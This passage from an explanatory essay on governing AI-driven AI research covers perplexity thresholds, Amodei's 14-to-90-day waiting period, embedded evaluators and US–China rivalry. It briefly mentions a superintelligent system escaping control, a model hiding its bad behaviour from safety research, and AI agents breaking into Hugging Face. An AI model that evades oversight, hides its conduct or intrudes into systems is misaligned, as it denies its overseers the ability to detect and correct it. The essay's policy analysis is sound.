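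The company also wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. It argues that even a perfectly aligned system might escape control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

### What to measure at a threshold

OpenAI would base its thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has $N$ tokens and the model gave a probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then

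$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Unlike most benchmarks, perplexity improves gradually and doesn't require people to keep writing harder questions.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of a half, its perplexity on that word is 2. A model that treats the word as one token with a probability of a quarter has a perplexity of 4, although both predicted the word equally well. Researchers can correct for this, but they also need to test the models on the same text and be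 sure that none of them was trained on it.

Pachocki also accepts that perplexity doesn't measure gains from step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness in using a perplexity threshold to prevent an explosion, because a company could make a model much better at AI research through later training without moving it towards the threshold. Tests of research ability would be harder to design, but they would measure the danger more directly.

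### A speed limit measured in days

By the end of November 2026, companies had put a few of these ideas into practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a possible law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. He wants the law to include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on the overall pace.

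Under Amodei's proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a leading model or use it internally, and regulators could block either step. To control the overall pace of development, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. A company could not train or release a model beyond a threshold unless safety had improved to match. He didn't propose values for the thresholds.

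Amodei's most specific idea is the speed limit. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, though it could use it for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, perhaps longer in future.

A waiting rule would deliberately impose the minimum time per round that, as Ord showed, keeps self-improvement from running to infinity. The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose each new model doubles the efficiency of AI software and the rest of the round takes no time. With today's doubling time at 4.5 months, the figure that Chan and colleagues started from, the limits are roughly:

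| Waiting period | Most rounds in a year | Fastest pace compared with today's |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 10 times |
| 60 days | 6 | 2.3 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 1.5 times |

A 14-day wait would therefore still allow the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible after full automation. Training time would make the true pace slower. But a new model may bring more than one doubling, and researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. A company might also avoid the proposed legal limit by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a much more capable model.

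Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait for each generation badly inadequate. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of ability. The waits would then total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's proposed law. Häggström thinks companies should stop altogether.

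Anthropic's other, longer delay moved the start of training for its next major model from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic says no safety incident prompted the decision. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving abilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller research projects continue, so the delay will slow Anthropic's progress by less than six weeks.

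OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and has now published how their perplexity changed over time. These steps are more credible than a statement of principles because the companies gave something up to take them. But Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, which the company can end at any time.

### Cheating, rivals and lost cures

Any agreement to slow down gives each participant a reason to cheat. Large training runs are fairly easy to detect because they need many chips. Automated research is harder to detect because the same data centre could be used to serve customers one hour and improve the next model the following hour. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve this by watching the work itself.

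Evaluators have so far seen less than Dario Amodei promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment but thinks companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. The writer also expects that a company could easily satisfy a rule on risk reports without being candid, by writing one document for the regulator and another for its own use. METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, but its evaluators still learned much more than outsiders could have, which supports a middle position.

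Rivalry between states is a harder problem. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China has some reason for suspicion, since Amodei wants its cooperation on safety while the United States still restricts its access to advanced chips.

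ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead, because Chinese companies would then have less American work to copy. These companies learn from the answers of American models, copy methods that have already succeeded and use similar training exercises. The paper estimates that they are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely.

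Limits on computing would also set the leader back less than they seem to. If each step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, a company that gives up half its computing falls behind by only about a third of a step.

This is a good reply to the claim that China gains a month for every month the US delays. The reply is weaker if a performance explosion is possible. At ten times the present pace, six months of research would produce as much progress as five years does today, so a rival that secretly let its AI research accelerate could quickly overtake a cautious leader. China's shortage of chips makes that less likely, but nobody knows how few chips an explosion would need.

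ChinaTalk also considers making American companies wait longer before releasing new models to the public. That would give Chinese companies less to copy while Americans tested the models for safety, but it would not slow research inside the laboratory. In a performance explosion, the delay could leave the public with old models while companies used far stronger ones to build the next generation.

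Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring cures years or decades sooner. This objection applies most strongly to a complete halt. If most of AI's benefits come from using existing abilities in more kinds of work, as Erdil and Barnett expect, a limit on automated AI research would still allow much of the benefit. The same limit would do much more harm if better AI research is the main route to new cures.

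### Which abilities come first

Some researchers care more about the order in which AI capabilities arrive than about the overall speed of progress. They want AI that helps people defend themselves to come before AI that helps others attack them.

Biology is one example of why the order in which capabilities arrive matters. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Equal progress in design would therefore favour the attacker, so better medical defences or reliable safeguards against misuse need to come first.

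In cybersecurity, the same ability often helps both defenders and attackers, because a system that finds a flaw in a program can help someone repair it or exploit it. Developers can still give defenders access first, so they can repair important software before attackers get the same tool.

Commercial incentives won't reliably lead developers to build capabilities in a safe order. *Book Review* reports Paul Christiano's worry that AI will be better at goals people can measure, such as clicks or profits, than at vaguer ones such as being useful to society. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure than ability, especially if a model hides its bad behaviour.

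Governments could correct this by offering prizes, tax relief or computing time for alignment research and defensive technology. They could also promise in advance to buy a successful product, such as a treatment for a neglected disease. Under breadth growth, these incentives could directly change which abilities arrive first.

An explosion would leave less time to choose, since many abilities might arrive within months of each other. The important decision would then be how a company first uses each new research system. Amodei's waiting period partly governs that decision, because it would give safety researchers up to three months with a much more capable model before anyone could use it to build the next one. That early access is probably a better reason for the rule than the delay itself.

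### When the other model is right

Governments and companies have to choose precautions before they know which model of progress is correct. The table compares what each group of measures would achieve in both cases:

| Measures | If breadth growth is right | If a performance explosion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded services, limits on generality, gradual release and adaptation | They fit the problem well. Faults appear in one field at a time, and institutions can learn from weaker systems. | They protect users at first but may miss the strongest systems inside laboratories. Lessons from released models soon become outdated. |
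| Measuring, reporting on and pacing automated AI research | Reports help show that no explosion is under way. Strict limits on pace delay some benefits and do little about misuse in ordinary work. | They target the source of the danger and may buy time, provided companies comply and rivals don't race ahead in secret. |

Independent evaluators inside companies are valuable under both models. If AI spreads gradually, they can find faults before a product reaches the public. If research accelerates, they may be the only outsiders who notice in time. Secure computers and good monitoring are also useful under both models, because the agents broke into Hugging Face without any intelligence explosion. The same is true of defences that take years to build, such as the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

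A waiting period can also work under either model, because it slows research only slightly when feedback is weak and the danger is low, and most when an explosion is under way. If a new AI system would make AI research 10% faster than the old one does, a 90-day wait loses about nine days of progress. If it would make research ten times as fast, the same wait holds back more than two years of progress at the old pace.

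An indefinite halt to AI research has no such flexibility. It would sacrifice almost as much if the fear of an explosion turned out to be mistaken, and it could build up a compute overhang if chip production continued. A ban on general systems would sacrifice a similar amount if the breadth growth model is right, yet an AI system specialised in AI research could still fall outside it. Both measures might be justified if the danger is great enough, but they need stronger evidence than audits, secure laboratories or a waiting period do.
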